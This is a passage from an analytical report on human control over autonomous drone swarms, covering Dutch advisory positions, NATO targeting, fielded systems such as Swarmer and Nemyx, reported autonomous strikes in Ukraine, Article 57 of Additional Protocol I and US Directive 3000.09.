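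*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a drone that needed no communications, though a pilot stood by to take over. The drone relied on a map drawn by a human, so people had decided where it could operate and what it would look for. The drone then selected which object to hit.

Some of these limits were tight compared with the hour in the valley, but even a mission this short leaves time for a civilian to drive into a small area. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 2.8 kilometres in 200 seconds and 4.4 kilometres in 320. The successful strike is evidence that the drone could find and rank military vehicles, but it provides little evidence about whether the drone would have spared a bus.

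Ranking always puts some object first, even when none of the intended targets is present. If the artillery has left the valley and only the families' vehicles remain, one of those vehicles will rank highest. The people who set the limits therefore also have to decide how closely an object must match the profile before a drone may attack it.

The demonstration took place before any procurement order or use in combat. It is also far easier to provide a pilot who is ready to take over one drone for five minutes than people who could take over twelve drones for an hour.

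### The Dutch councils and the "wider loop"

In 2015 AIV/CAVV said that people have control when a commander chooses the kind of target, the area and the time, and the drones choose the objects, as long as people make the decisions around the weapon properly. The councils used "narrow loop" for the weapon's own selection and attack of targets, and "wider loop" for the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose weapons and consider the risk to civilians. Neither term depends on the number of machines.

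The councils argued that an autonomous weapon follows rules people wrote for responding to sensor signals, and so doesn't really decide anything. With a rifle, the final human decision to use force comes just before the shot, but with an autonomous weapon it comes earlier, when the commander decides to activate it. The commander therefore needs more detailed knowledge than with other weapons, including how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether the target profile could also match things that shouldn't be attacked.

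On this view, people would lose meaningful control if they could no longer predict how a weapon would behave. The councils thought this could happen in the long term if weapons learned to change their own rules. People would also lose meaningful control if a machine set the military objective and chose when and where to deploy itself, but the councils doubted that any state would want such a weapon. They saw no need for new law.

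It is unclear how the 2015 position applies to the valley. The commander made an informed decision, chose a military target and limited the attack, and so may have exercised meaningful control even if the drones later kill a family. The councils recognised that control is harder when a weapon moves through a changing area for a long time. They might have considered an hour too long, but they gave no test for when a plan stops being good enough.

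They came closer to one when they revised their advice in 2021. AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the English edition, calls for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of what it calls semi-autonomous ones, which remain under some human control. It also proposes criteria for how much autonomy is acceptable:

- *Target*: a system that only shoots down incoming missiles can have more autonomy than one that attacks people.
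- *Duration*: far-reaching autonomy is acceptable only for a limited time, because civilians may enter the area.
- *Area*: it must be limited, and the targets clearly defined.
- *Circumstances*: more autonomy is acceptable where the state keeps civilians out or where no opponent can interfere, and less where many civilians are present.
- *Operator*: people should be able to monitor the weapon from a distance and intervene, especially if it may kill. It should switch itself off if it operates for longer or over a larger area than planned.

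These criteria fit the valley example much better. The drones have an hour, an enemy is present and nobody is keeping civilians out, so the commander should shorten the attack or make sure someone can watch it and stop it.

The proposed ban is harder to apply because the councils changed what they meant by "fully autonomous". In 2015 the term meant a machine that carries out the entire targeting process. In the later report it means one that selects and attacks specific targets without human involvement, and the councils object in particular to weapons in which nobody can intervene. The twelve drones would probably count as semi-autonomous with a working link, but without one they might fall under the ban, even though a person chose the valley and the kind of target.

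In their reply for the government, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, accepted the call for a ban in full. They called the criteria a good basis for regulation, and some treaty proposals contain similar limits (see the later section on law and policy). But they declined to fix a definition of meaningful human control, because a missile approaching a ship on the open sea calls for different restrictions than a chaotic battle in a crowded city. They also wanted a ban to exclude existing defences such as Patriot but still be broad enough to have a practical effect. The Netherlands had moved from wanting to clarify existing law to supporting a ban, but it had not decided whether the ban would cover a swarm without a link.

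### How military targeting spreads out decisions

The idea of the wider loop depends on what people actually do in the targeting process. Merel Ekelhof, who observed the Dutch councils' meetings in 2015, later studied this by joining targeting courses and exercises and talking to more than fifty military practitioners. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) explains that NATO treats targeting as a cycle of six phases and that many people contribute to each decision.

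NATO's targeting process begins with its member states, meeting in the North Atlantic Council, who approve broad sets of targets and set political restrictions. The commander of the operation turns these into military objectives and tasks, with rules on how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Staff then look for targets that serve those objectives, check them and rank them by priority. Other staff work out which weapon, or which means other than force, would have the desired effect on each target. In the later phases, forces are assigned, the mission is carried out and the results are assessed. The phases overlap, and staff return to earlier ones when they learn something new.

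Ekelhof concludes from this that anyone who looks only at the weapon misses much of the human control, because armed forces select targets in several phases, often long before they choose a weapon. They also miss some of the places where people could lose control. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and software that sorts intelligence can influence an attack even if a pilot flies every aircraft by hand. Ekelhof thinks such software could increase human control by helping people understand the situation better, or reduce it if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

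The process has weaknesses even without new technology. Political guidance can be vague. Ekelhof also quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing", in which they lose sight of why they are attacking.

For the valley, a careful process would give the commander sound reasons for choosing the area, a map of nearby villages and perhaps a warning that people might flee through the valley. But its checks suit targets that staff can examine one by one, such as a particular bridge. When the commander authorises attacks on any artillery in the valley, staff can check the description and the area, but not the objects the drones will find there. They can also revise the plan when they hear about the families, but the revision cannot reach the drones without a link. Ekelhof's account describes well where human judgement enters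 an attack, but it does not settle whether that judgement is still sound forty minutes later.

### The objection that planning is not enough

Boulanin and colleagues agree that armed forces need safeguards throughout the chain of command, but argue that earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use. The people who use the weapon have to judge the specific attack and be reasonably certain of its effects in that place. A commander who knew nothing about a nearby town would lack that certainty, even if many officials had approved the operation.

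Amoroso and Tamburrini go further in their criticism of the Dutch position of 2015. They give human control three purposes: a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, someone should be answerable if an attack breaks the law, and a human being should decide whether to take a life. Planning can help establish who is answerable, since investigators can find out who set the limits. It is a poor safeguard against malfunctions, because planners can prevent only the failures they foresee. If control anywhere in the wider loop is sufficient, almost any weapon will meet the requirement, because people always make some decisions before a launch.

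Their alternative is to match the form of control to the weapon and its use. By default, people would have to choose the targets themselves. Weaker control, such as a veto, would be allowed only in exceptional cases that states had agreed on, depending on the weapon's target, its task and where it operates. A gun that defends a ship against missiles might qualify, because its targets are distinctive and people can't react fast enough, but a swarm that hunts for artillery in a valley that civilians can enter almost certainly would not.

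Under that rule, the drones would find the guns and wait for a person to choose among them. An operator who looked carefully might see the families and hold back. But requiring a human choice can again leave the operator with too many targets and too little time, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon whose operator rubber-stamps its choices is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The rule also makes the attack depend on the link to the operator. If the enemy jams that link, the attack fails and the guns can keep shelling the town that the families fled.

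### Control without live oversight

Some people deny that control requires a person who can watch and intervene. AIV/CAVV made the historical case in 2015, in response to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that had demanded that a commander be fully aware of the target area and able to call off an attack quickly. The councils replied that people have fought without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that aborting an attack in flight became possible only with modern weapons. If control required the ability to abort, older weapons such as cannons would never have been under human control.

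The comparison with older weapons is a good reply to a demand for perfect awareness, but a less convincing defence of a long search. A cannonball lands within seconds, roughly where the gunner aimed it, so very little can change in the meantime. But the twelve drones fly for up to an hour and strike objects that the commander has never seen. The comparison would be much better support for a swarm that strikes known guns a minute after launch.

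Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, opposed autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even if they would save lives. But AIV/CAVV report that he thought it could be useful to count a person's advance assessment, for a clearly defined area and a limited period, as a form of human control.

Some prefer the term "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control", because it emphasises the commander's instructions over an operator's direct handling of the machine. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before deploying autonomous systems, for operations that are too fast for human reactions or too slow for human concentration. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient tells doctors what to do if the patient later becomes unable to decide. Writing the directive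 beforehand would give commanders time to deliberate, and the document would record who had authorised what.

Requiring the commander to write down what the drones should do if civilians arrive would improve the attack on the valley in at least one respect, because the commander would have to think about the nearby town. The directive might shorten the attack, require the drones to break off when they detect a column of vehicles, or allow the mission only if someone can watch the road.

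A commander's directive also differs from a patient's because software carries it out. Doctors can notice that circumstances have changed in ways the patient never imagined and ask what the patient would have wanted. If the families arrive on tractors with long trailers and the commander's directive mentions only cars and buses, no one in the valley will consider whether the commander meant to include them.

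## What tested and fielded systems let the operator do

Operators rely more on limits set before launch when the system lets them do less afterwards. Most information about current systems comes from their manufacturers, who write far more about hitting targets than about calling off an attack.

Ukrainian units use two of these systems in combat. With Pasika ("apiary"), from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, one operator launches several FPV drones and switches between them. Swarmer's software usually coordinates one scout and two bombers. In the United States, Auterion has tested its Nemyx swarm software with live warheads. Shield AI has tested its Hivemind software in Oklahoma with two very different kinds of aircraft. The Pentagon is holding a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would let one person direct a mixed fleet. China has shown a system called Atlas on state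 television. The last two rows of the table cover weapons that have reportedly killed people without a human choosing the target.

| System and status | Machines per operator | Who picks the target | Can the operator change the objective in flight? | Can the operator stop the attack? | What happens without a link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika, in combat | Several, exact number unclear | The operator | Yes, by switching to a drone and redirecting it | Yes, before ordering the strike; unclear once a drone has locked on | Unclear |
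| Swarmer, in combat | Usually 3, reportedly up to 8 | The operator, or in another mode the drones, within an area the operator marks | Can order new strikes; unclear whether the search area can change | Yes, by aborting the mission | Unclear if contact fails completely |
| Nemyx, live-fire test in Florida | 3 | The operator | Unclear | Can disarm the whole swarm; unclear for a single drone | Each drone still tries to hit its target |
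| Hivemind, test in Oklahoma | Unclear | Unclear, but the software reassigned targets among the drones | Yes, through a relay aircraft | Unclear | The software carries on by itself |
| Orchestrator, competition under way | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Atlas, shown on state television | Up to 96, according to Chinese media | The software, in the broadcast | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
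| Drones near Bakhmut, one test in combat | 10 drones, number of operators unclear | The drones, within an area people chose | No | No | They flew without one |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, attack on a city | Unclear | The drone, at a gas station people chose | No | No | It flew without one |

### The size of the groups

The groups used in combat are small. Swarmer's typical group has three drones, though Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* mentions cases with eight. The company has tested groups of up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. It designed the software for up to 690. Sine's founders told Hambling (2025), in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, that current Pasika users fly small numbers of drones, but gave no figure. They expect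 one operator to manage dozens eventually.

Even three drones per operator overstates the saving in people, because Swarmer's crew also includes a planner and a navigator. Three people therefore run three drones, not counting anyone who loads or launches them. The software would save staff only if the same crew could handle more drones. With 25, there would be about eight per person.

Communications are one obstacle to larger groups of drones. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the networks. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the networks through which drones share data are hard to scale up.

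Ukrainian sources also disagree about how advanced swarms are. Danylo Tsvok, a Ukrainian official, told AFP that they were "currently in the testing phase" (Malay Mail, 2026). But Swarmer dates the first combat use of its software to April 2024, and *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) relays a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since then. Both could be right if Tsvok means larger swarms and the company counts every flight that used its software. The only published count from a user comes from an anonymous officer, who said their unit had used the system more than a hundred times, partly to lay mines.

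Tests have involved more drones. In January 2026 one operator in Florida struck three targets with three drones. A month earlier in Munich, Auterion used Nemyx to run ten aircraft from three manufacturers, eight for attack and two for surveillance. The largest test the company has detailed used 20 drones in Hawaii in November 2025. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the software could support hundreds. That is a claim about the design, since the demonstrations were much smaller.

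The Hawaii exercise also shows why the number of drones can be a poor measure of how much work the operator has. Kirkendall (2025), writing for Auterion in *How Auterion’s Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC*, says that soldiers with no piloting experience could fly coordinated strikes after two hours of training. In one simulated attack, they sent a swarm against four vehicles, so the operator had four targets to judge regardless of the number of drones. At the 15 seconds per target assumed earlier, that would take one minute. If 20 drones each had a separate target, it would take five minutes, and 96 targets would take 24 minutes.

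Nobody has shown publicly that one person can control 96 drones. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that an Atlas launch vehicle carries 48 drones and that one command vehicle can manage up to 96, or two full launchers. It compared this to one person flying a hundred kites on a single string. But the footage showed an attack on only three targets. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* cautions that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts. A separate Chinese claim of 200 drones per person is more than twice the number reported for Atlas, and the broadcast doesn't support it.

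Large attacks are not evidence of large swarms either. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow stretch of front. A Straits Times article on the strikes suggests that swarms may have played a role, but hundreds of pilots could have flown the drones separately. Russia also launches hundreds of drones in a single attack, but Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian officer, told Janes that these attacks differ from a swarm and that drones do not all arrive at once after flying 200 km.

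### Who chooses what to hit

With Pasika, the operator marks areas on a map, and the drones fly there and circle. The operator then looks through each drone's camera in turn, identifies targets and orders strikes. This is close to a series of narrow loops, except that the operator doesn't have to fly each drone to the area first. Sine's founders insist that Pasika is neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller.

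Because the drones wait, the operator can judge one target at a time, though the wait may be short in practice. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, told the magazine that Pasika is highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might be too fast to stop with individual drones. An operator facing such an assault has several drones ready and strong reasons to use them quickly. In that situation, the distance to civilians probably matters more than how carefully the operator studies each picture.

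Pasika can also send bombers to buildings and firing positions that people have located beforehand. The operator still chooses the target, but may do so before launch, and different people may be in the building by the time the bomber arrives. Pasika therefore offers more than one level of control, and an army could buy it for the first method and later rely mostly on this one.

Swarmer's operator marks a zone for the scout to search, watches the video it sends back and orders strikes on particular targets. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. After a strike order, the software decides which bomber goes first, based on distance, remaining battery power and bombs.

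The company describes another mode that leaves much more to the drones. According to The Air Current, an operator who is confident that an area contains no civilians or friendly forces can mark it as a "kill box", and the drones select targets inside it. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's global chief executive, gives the example of ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems in an area. Kupriienko says the person who assigns the task remains responsible for making sure there are no civilians there, just as with rocket artillery.

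Alex Fink, who heads the company's American side, told AFP that technology can't yet be trusted to decide "what's a valid target" and that humans should be in charge. The two executives may have different decisions in mind. In the kill box, a person decides that tanks in the area are valid targets, while the software decides which objects are tanks. A weapon that works this way is autonomous under the explanation the UN group's chair gave in September 2026, even though a human made the legal judgement about tanks.

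It is uncertain whether anyone has used this mode in combat. Kupriienko told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua that automatic target recognition was not yet in use, and in all the detailed accounts of Swarmer's combat missions, an operator orders the strikes. When he spoke to dev.ua, the kill box may have been a plan, or a mode the company had built but not released. His comparison with artillery has the same weakness as the Dutch councils' comparison with cannons, because drones may keep searching an area while people move into it.

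In the Florida test, the operator clicked on three targets. Auterion (2026) states that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, kept the drones apart and guided them to impact. Meier called it a sign of trust that the US military had put live warheads on drones "not directly controlled by the operator" (Hambling, 2026, *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*). The drones were not an autonomous weapon in this test, because a person had chosen every target.

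In CCTV's footage of Atlas, the system supposedly worked out by itself which of three similar-looking vehicles was the command vehicle, opened the launcher and sent drones after it. If the broadcast is accurate, software made a choice that Swarmer's operator makes from the scout's video. But the footage doesn't establish whether a person had to confirm the choice before launch. Picking out a target among three vehicles on a test range is also easier than doing so on a road that carries buses and ambulances.

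### Changing the mission and calling it off

The clearest example of changing an objective in flight is Shield AI's test in Oklahoma, which the company announced in June 2026. A V-BAT aircraft, which can stay in the air for hours, flew high above a group of faster Hornet strike drones made by Destinus and relayed messages between them and the ground station. According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), which passes on reports from RBC-Ukraine and Defence Blog, the V-BAT forwarded new tasks and coordinates even when jamming disrupted the direct signal to the Hornets.

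The relay solves only part of the problem of retasking, because Hivemind also changed the aircraft's courses and redistributed targets among them without human intervention. Suppose an operator wants to spare a vehicle that an ambulance crew has just reached, and sees on the display that the second drone is heading for it. By the time the order arrives, the software could have given that target to the fourth drone. An order to spare the vehicle would still work, but an order to the second drone might stop the wrong attack. InternetUA's account does not specify which kind of order the operator can give or how many drones took part, and it mentions neither an abort nor live warheads.

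Swarmer's operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a limit meant to make the signal harder to detect and jam. If an abort order has to wait for the next transmission, it waits 30 seconds on average and up to a minute. The supervisor in the earlier example, who needed 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop one drone, would then need a minute on average. Swarmer's operator may therefore be unable to stop a strike in its last few seconds. However, a bomber may take more than a minute to reach its target, and an order that arrives after the first bomb can still prevent the rest.

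Kupriienko makes a stronger claim about larger groups. A human can step in if something goes wrong with one drone, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible", Kryzhanivska reports. This is an unusual admission from a company that also advertises human control, and it is hard to reconcile with the operator's power to abort. It might refer to correcting individual drones in a large swarm, whereas the operator aborts the mission for the whole group of three. Kupriienko uses "swarm" only for a group with no leader, in which every drone has information about all the others and can decide independently. If the operator diverts one drone, another may therefore replace it.

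Kupriienko concludes that engineers have to prepare the swarm for failures, including lost communications, navigation errors, faulty payloads and a changing battlefield. The company models its testing on that of self-driving cars and tries to trace every error to its cause so that it doesn't happen again. That should make the software more reliable, but it does less for an operator who wants to stop a correctly working drone when the situation changes, such as when civilians arrive beside a tank.

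The stop order for Nemyx disarms the whole swarm. Meier attributes it to a certified safety system but describes no way to cancel a single target. Kirkendall stresses that in the Hawaii exercise, the drones attacked without further operator input once someone had designated the vehicles. The company presents this as a benefit and leaves open whether the operator could still have called off the attack.

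The Pentagon's competition could require better answers, but the department has published little about what it measures. According to ExecutiveGov, the Orchestrator should work with any vehicle and give operators one way to assign tasks, supervise the machines and keep track of what they are doing. Companies must pass increasingly difficult rounds to stay in the competition, and the best go straight to contracts for large-scale use. The published criteria include the operator's workload and how well the software integrates different vehicles, but not how quickly an operator can cancel a single attack or how often an operator notices a wrong one.

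DIU has two aims for the software, and they may conflict. General Donovan demanded that operators have a clear understanding, and he also wanted forces to act at a faster tempo to overwhelm an enemy. Software can help with both up to a point, for example by taking over route planning. Beyond that point, a faster tempo leaves operators less time for understanding, and the department has not announced which aim will take priority.

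### When contact breaks off

Meier told Hambling that a Nemyx drone still tries to strike its target after losing all contact. In Florida the operator had clicked on each target, so a drone that lost contact would have carried out a human decision that nobody could reverse.

A swarm is more likely to lose contact with its operator than to lose its ability to coordinate. Meier points out that jamming the signal between a drone and an operator many miles away takes relatively little power, while drones that fly close together are much harder to cut off from one another.

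Swarmer's software lets drones continue missions with limited communications, and in April 2026 the company announced a partnership with the Ukrainian firm HIMERA to add radios that resist jamming. Better radios make an abort command more likely to get through. Kupriienko lists lost communications among the failures a swarm has to handle, but has not said whether a bomber that loses all contact would drop its bombs or turn back.

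The founders of Sine, which makes Pasika, mostly discuss the loss of satellite navigation. Pasika's drones can find their position from the signals of small radio units nearby, so they remain stable and controllable when GPS fails. That helps an operator who still has contact with them. The founders did not discuss what happens if a drone loses contact while circling or after locking onto a target. The obvious default for a circling drone would be to return, while the outcome for a drone that has locked on depends on its guidance module, which other companies supply.

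Hivemind is designed to fly missions where an enemy blocks both GPS and communications. It relies on its own sensors, the plan it received before launch and the behaviour of the other aircraft, rather than waiting for an operator's commands. The operator can change the objective while the relay works. If the relay fails, the only human instructions the aircraft have are the original plan and any updates they have already received.

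Drones can coordinate without radio. The Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, each corresponding to a target priority. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over the target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn and lead its followers to do the same, so a single error can spread through the group. Jamming can't interrupt this coordination, but it also gives the operator no way to send a correction.

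None of these defaults is technically necessary. RUSI's Tollast writes that it would not be difficult to enable a group of drones under one operator to reroute or return when they encounter electronic warfare. If a system carries on without contact with its operator, its makers or buyers probably valued completing the attack more than being able to call it off.

### Two attacks in which software is said to have chosen the target

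The report about Bakhmut comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He told New Scientist about the attack at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The account became public on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the event as unconfirmed, dates the test to about mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

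The ten quadcopters flew in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones at all, not even video, so nobody could have changed their objective or stopped them. Any confirmation of the deaths had to come from other sources. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two combatants were killed.

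By this account, people limited the attack only by place and by the number of drones. The drones did not need to distinguish a soldier who was fighting from one who was surrendering, because everything in the area counted as a target. Kokhanovskyy described no safeguard for a Ukrainian patrol or a villager who might have been there. The planners may have been certain that only Russian soldiers were present, but they had no way to correct a mistake after launch.

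The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from a manufacturer who benefits from a reputation for advanced weapons. But Kokhanovskyy had little to gain from admitting to something that many governments want to ban, and he said the company had not repeated the test. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost the post of defence minister, provided some indirect support when he told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. His statement makes such a test more plausible but does not confirm this one.

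Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 autonomous drones to intercept aerial attacks, which requires a human decision only at the last step, before the attack. This oddly reverses the usual argument about risk, because the weapon sent against people required no such decision, while this one is meant to shoot down other machines.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are much better documented. The attack on 6 July 2026 killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza and Kramer. Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They said the one from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images that guided the drone and the code listing the targets it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

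Reporters for The New York Times saw the remains of two such drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Russia is therefore very likely using the hardware, which costs a few hundred dollars and is available from resellers. But Nvidia could not confirm what the software did on a particular flight. The evidence for that is the code and the lack of antennas, both of which come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

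Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the air defence commander in Zaporizhzhia, spoke of machines making decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track certain objects. These descriptions of the drone's autonomy are compatible, because people had chosen the gas station and the kind of object, and the drone had to find a matching object when it got there.

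The drone hit a wall on the way to the gas station and does not appear to have selected the three people it killed as its target. A navigation failure seems to have been the immediate cause of their deaths, and that can also happen to a drone with a pilot. But because the drone had no link, nobody could see the student running and steer it away.

Local air defence officials say Russia has been sending these drones against military recruitment centres and against pumps and propane tanks at gas stations. People had picked a place where civilians buy fuel before the software had any target to choose. A camera link and an abort button would have let the operators spare those civilians, but it is doubtful that they would have tried.

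## What law and military policy require of the operator

An abort button protects civilians only if the operator wants to use it or is required to. The law of armed conflict requires operators to stop some attacks. As Anews points out, that law already applies to autonomous weapons, even though states have no treaty specific to them.

### Duties before and during an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Four duties matter most to someone who supervises weapons:

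- *Distinction*: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- *Precautions*: do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low.
- *Cancellation*: cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

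Article 57 contains the duties of precaution and cancellation. It places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It does not specify who must cancel an attack, and lawyers generally take that duty to apply to anyone who can stop the attack, including an operator.

The duty to cancel an attack arises only when the reason to cancel "becomes apparent", which may not happen when one person supervises many machines. A pilot who sees an ambulance on camera has to turn away, but a supervisor looking at twelve symbols on a map may never learn that the ambulance is there, and so may never come under a duty to cancel. The duty to take precautions partly addresses this problem, since a commander who could have given the supervisor a video feed and chose not to may have neglected a feasible precaution.

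Article 57 does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. But if nobody can cancel an attack after launch, the people who plan it have to do all the checking beforehand.

### What is feasible with fifty weapons

Several treaties and national declarations define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. If fifty drones each find a target in the same minute, the operator can check four targets in that minute, at the 15 seconds per check assumed earlier.

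The operator cannot check the other 46. If feasibility depended only on what the operator could do at that moment, an army could reduce its legal duties by giving each operator more weapons. It makes more sense to judge the decision that put the operator in this position. Article 57 supports this because it requires precautions in the choice of "means and methods of attack", and a plan for one operator to run fifty drones that all strike at once is arguably a method. The planners could have used fewer drones, added operators, spaced out the strikes or made the drones wait for approval.

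There are reasons not to set a strict limit on how many machines one operator may supervise. The law has never required a fixed number of observers per gun. An army with two trained operators and a town under bombardment may have no better option than to give each operator many machines, and investigators have to judge a commander by the information available at the time. The right ratio also depends on where the machines are used. Fifty drones attacking known rocket launchers in an empty desert need less supervision than five drones searching a town.

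These objections show that a ratio of fifty drones to one operator can be lawful in some attacks, but the choice of ratio is still open to legal judgement. A commander who assigned fifty drones to one operator because the software allowed it, without asking how many targets one person could check, would struggle to show that they had done everything feasible.

It also matters whether the fifty strikes count as one attack. Several states, including Britain, declared when they joined the protocol that they would weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its separate parts. Suppose 49 drones are heading for launchers in open country and one for a launcher beside a family's house. The harm to the family might not be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying fifty launchers, but it could be if only one launcher counts, so treating the strikes as one attack makes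 the strike beside the house easier to justify. The duty to keep civilian harm low still applies, so an operator who knows about the family and can divert that drone without losing much should do so.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

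The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required* (2025) that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The policy does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, and people can exercise the judgement it requires well before the strike.

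Horowitz gives the example of a future uncrewed aircraft ordered to shoot down enemy bombers. The commander who authorises the mission exercises the judgement and is responsible for the result, although nobody approves individual missile launches. Horowitz thinks such a weapon would be easier to justify against ships and aircraft than against people, and expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight because it would meet more varied targets and situations.

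Officials often describe a stricter rule than the written one. DiNapoli reports that in 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on defences against drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That wording could mean that a human approves the mission but not each strike.

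The same NDTV article, which carries Bloomberg reporting, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says that in current systems a human initiates actions, and predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas.

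Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Whether a group of drones needs this review depends on how the operator selects targets:

| What one operator does with twelve drones | Type of weapon under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Selects each of twelve tanks | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drones have no autonomous mode |
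| Orders an attack on one particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific group | No, if the drones have no autonomous mode |
| Orders an attack on any tanks in an area | Autonomous, because "tanks" is a general class | Yes |
| Supervises drones that defend a staffed base against a mass missile attack | Autonomous, with an operator who can intervene | No |

The reviewers must confirm, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its design and planned use account for the risks to anyone who is not a target, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

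The reviewers' list does not include the number of weapons per operator. If an army increases an operator's drones from five to fifty and the operator still selects every target, the drones remain semi-autonomous and need no senior review, although the operator has a tenth of the time for each. Ordinary testing might reveal the problem, since the directive requires realistic trials and an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour, but the directive sets no minimum decision time or maximum workload.

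The directive's definition of "operator-supervised" comes close to indirectly limiting how many machines one person may supervise. A weapon meets the definition only if its design lets operators stop attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a supervisor has so many machines that a veto would usually come too late, the weapon does not seem to meet the definition, and a defensive system that does not meet it should lose its exemption from review. However, the definition depends on the design, and the directive does not require anyone to measure how many attacks one person can actually stop.

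### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum doesn't specify whether people must be able to do this during a flight or whether correcting the software before the next mission is enough. A weapon that flies for an hour without a link would have difficulty meeting the first standard, but much less difficulty meeting the second.

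The White House also wants to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces rely on, which would leave only the government able to switch a weapon off. This followed a dispute earlier in the year in which the Pentagon acted against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

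The Pentagon had not issued a new directive by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI summarises in *Смерть от тысячи порезов* ("Death by a thousand cuts", 2026). It appears not to have issued one since, so the 2023 directive is still the best guide to US policy.

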